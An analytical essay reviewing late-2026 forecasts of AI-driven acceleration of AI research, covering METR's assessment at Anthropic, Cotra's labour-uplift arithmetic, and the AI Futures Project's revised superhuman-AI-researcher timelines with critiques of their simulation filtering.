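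Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need these to rebuild the estimate or judge whether the acceleration will last.

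An outside reader therefore has to decide how far to trust METR. It took no payment, kept control of its conclusions and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. Its access also revealed information that Anthropic's public report had obscured. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

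### Why doubling progress takes so much extra labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained why AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it doubles the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the redacted evidence.

AI improves through better software and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimated that software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. The growth rates in Kwa's February model give a factor of 2.6. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

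Better software requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times for a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the required increase in labour keeps growing. Her final estimate was an increase of about 10 times, though substantially higher or lower figures were plausible.

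In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal AI made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra thought it matched her figure surprisingly well, but her calculation depends too heavily on the weight given to labour relative to computing power for the match to mean much. For all progress to accelerate 1.7-fold, software must improve about 2.1 times as fast. If labour and computing power matter equally, that requires about 4.5 times as much labour, before allowing for discoveries getting harder. Kwa's model gives labour much less weight, and with his middle values labour would have to rise about 35-fold, far more than the staff reported. Either labour matters more than he assumed or AI is responsible for a smaller speed-up.

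Faster coding also doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same amount. In a discussion of a post by Kwa about Anthropic's code output, a reader described the extreme case. If programmers used to spend half their time on other work that can't be sped up, even instant coding can only double their output. People can usually rearrange their work to some extent, so the limit isn't strict, but an employee who feels 12 times faster at a task may be speeding up the company's progress by far less.

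### November: from METR's numbers to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest, had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029.

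Lifland had moved much further. His August forecast gave the AC a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which implies roughly 20% by the end of 2027. SAR is harder, so his probability for it must have been lower. Going from 20% to above 50% requires evidence at least four times as likely if SAR arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't.

The authors said METR's report was the biggest single reason. They inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which matches attributing 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's distribution had put less than 4% probability on an acceleration of at least 1.7 in November 2026.

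The size of this surprise depends heavily on which METR estimate is used. The estimate for all developers was 1.4, and attributing 80% of the increase above 1 to AI gives 1.32. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, so 1.32 is only slightly above his range. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its AI may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' AI. Under the first explanation, forecasters should move their dates much less.

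In November, the group also calculated that AI-driven acceleration, meaning how much AI speeds up AI progress, was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. It had said in August that reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the August range combined several kinds of prediction, including benchmarks and revenue.

### Five simple extrapolations

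The authors did not rely only on their full model. They also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
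| Davidson's toy model of self-improving software | sometime in 2027 |

Extrapolating research taste in a straight line gives a date of 2027, without assuming that automation will speed up progress beyond its current pace. Someone who doubts that AI will keep speeding up its own improvement could therefore still accept this date. To reject the date, they would have to dispute the measured pace, the relationship between ECI and research taste, or the level of taste required for SAR.

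Davidson's model helps less, because its date assumes that software can keep improving itself rapidly without more computing power, which many critics dispute. The uplift extrapolation gave the latest date even though it used self-reports, which the authors thought might be too high. Like the three anchors from August, most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is limited evidence that the dates are right.

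### Filtering the simulations

The authors also used their full model. They left its parameters' distributions unchanged but kept only the simulations in which AI-driven acceleration matched METR's estimate for November 2026. In those simulations, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027, only three months later.

Simulations in which AI's contribution reaches 1.7 by November 2026 are unusual. Most combine parameter values that make AI research taste high early on. In the median one, AI already has the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. In many, AI's contribution is also rising very steeply as it passes 1.7, so they reach SAR soon after.

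The authors then added a second condition, that AI-driven acceleration had been 1.2 in May 2026, which moved the forecast date for SAR later. The November value was already fixed, so a higher value in May means slower growth in between. If the amount AI adds rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled about every three and a half months. If it had been only 0.05 in May, it would have doubled about every month and a half. The second condition removed many simulations that matched the November figure but had grown faster than the May figure allows.

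The correction depends on the small amount that AI added in May. If it added 0.3 instead of 0.2, the doubling time rises from about 3.3 months to 4.9. Nobody could reliably distinguish 1.2 from 1.3 in May 2026, so the growth rate is even less certain than METR's estimate for November.

### When a surprise counts against the model

Filtering simulations in this way makes sense if the model is right and only its parameters are uncertain. Those that matched the evidence then show what is likely to happen next. But when a model assigns a probability of less than 4% to something that seems to have happened, an error in the measurement or the model could also explain the mismatch.

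An invented example shows how much measurement error matters. Suppose a model's median for AI-driven acceleration is 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. Suppose also that 1.3 and 3, the values METR would find unsurprising, mark an 80% interval, and that AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration above 1. The interval for AI's part is then 1.24 to 2.6. Combining the model's forecast with the measurement, assuming bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, gives a new median of about 1.36. A forecaster who trusts both the model and METR's error range should therefore end up much closer to the old forecast than to 1.7. Keeping only simulations near 1.7 treats the measurement as almost exact.

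A forecaster who distrusts the model has a good reason to revise further. Suppose a forecaster gave the model a 90% probability and another account of AI progress 10%, and an acceleration of 1.7 had a 4% chance under the model and a 40% chance under the alternative. If that acceleration then happens, the probability of the model falls to 0.9 × 0.04 / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.4), or about 47%. The forecaster should now put more than half of the weight on the alternative, but the filtered simulations can't show whether it implies an earlier or later date for SAR.

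One way to tell these cases apart is to check the surviving simulations against data not used in the filtering, such as revenue or time horizons. If the simulations match only through unlikely combinations of parameters, or get the other data wrong, the model probably needs rebuilding. The May figure was a partial test of this kind. Many simulations with the right level of acceleration had the wrong rate of growth.

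Lifland and colleagues accepted that their model had been wrong and looked for possible errors in its parameters and structure. They called this analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. It was therefore sensible to use simpler methods alongside the filtered model, since several of them would still hold if the model turned out to be badly built. It would have been safer to publish a wider distribution until they knew what had gone wrong. They said they had hurried because the topic was urgent. They also said that any modelling errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions, which is a strong claim for an analysis that was five days old.

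### Too far, or too late

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to SAR had appeared by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility, and noted that small differences in acceleration can shift an exponential forecast a lot. His disagreement with AI Futures Project is fairly small. A single outcome could hardly distinguish a forecast of 45% from one of 55%, even though only the second makes the event "likely".

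He was harsher about the timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and six weeks before the report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He asked what people had expected METR to find, and thought anyone who made a large change to their forecast in November should have made it earlier.

AI companies benefit when investors and customers believe that progress is fast, so outsiders were right to discount what they said. METR had less reason to exaggerate, and its own team had not expected substantial acceleration, so hearing the same claim from METR was new evidence even for someone who had already heard it from Anthropic. This justifies revising a forecast only for the part of the claim that the forecaster had discounted. A forecaster who gave the companies' statements no weight at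 all in September had made a mistake.

The run of revisions in one direction is only weak evidence that the group was moving too slowly each time and could have predicted its own revisions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would point the same way a quarter of the time. In 2025, the group had also moved its dates later.

Critics also disputed the step from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli objected that expertise outside AI research may depend on data that takes time to collect. This objection applies to the 35–65% forecast but not to the SAR forecast. METR's findings can't resolve it because they concern well-specified tasks. METR was uncertain how far the acceleration extended to wider abilities, and reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. For SAR to arrive in 2027,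 AI would have to become able to do so within about a year. Researchers at Anthropic told METR they saw "signs of life".

### Dates that assume nobody slows down

The group's dates are conditional on AI companies going as fast as technically possible. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. In August they all agreed to assume no slowdown, and corrected the documents. Some of the change in dates between April and August could therefore come from a change in what the authors were forecasting.

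To estimate when SAR will actually arrive, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. For example, if a slowdown is 40% likely, and SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, the overall probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 44%. Two people who agree about the technology could still give different dates because they disagree about politics.

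On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. A forecaster who moved every date by six weeks would shift the later research taste date from September to October or November 2027. AI Futures Project estimated that the decision would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay, so the company did not lose six weeks of progress.

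By that estimate, the delay is not a "substantial" slowdown, and the November forecasts still stand. But if companies agreed to the industry-wide pause of several months that the authors were calling for, and SAR did not arrive in 2027, nobody could say whether the original forecast had been too early. The authors could reduce this problem by stating now how long a delay must be to count as substantial. They could also forecast how much AI will speed up research at each ECI score, since people could check that relationship even if companies reached those scores later than planned.
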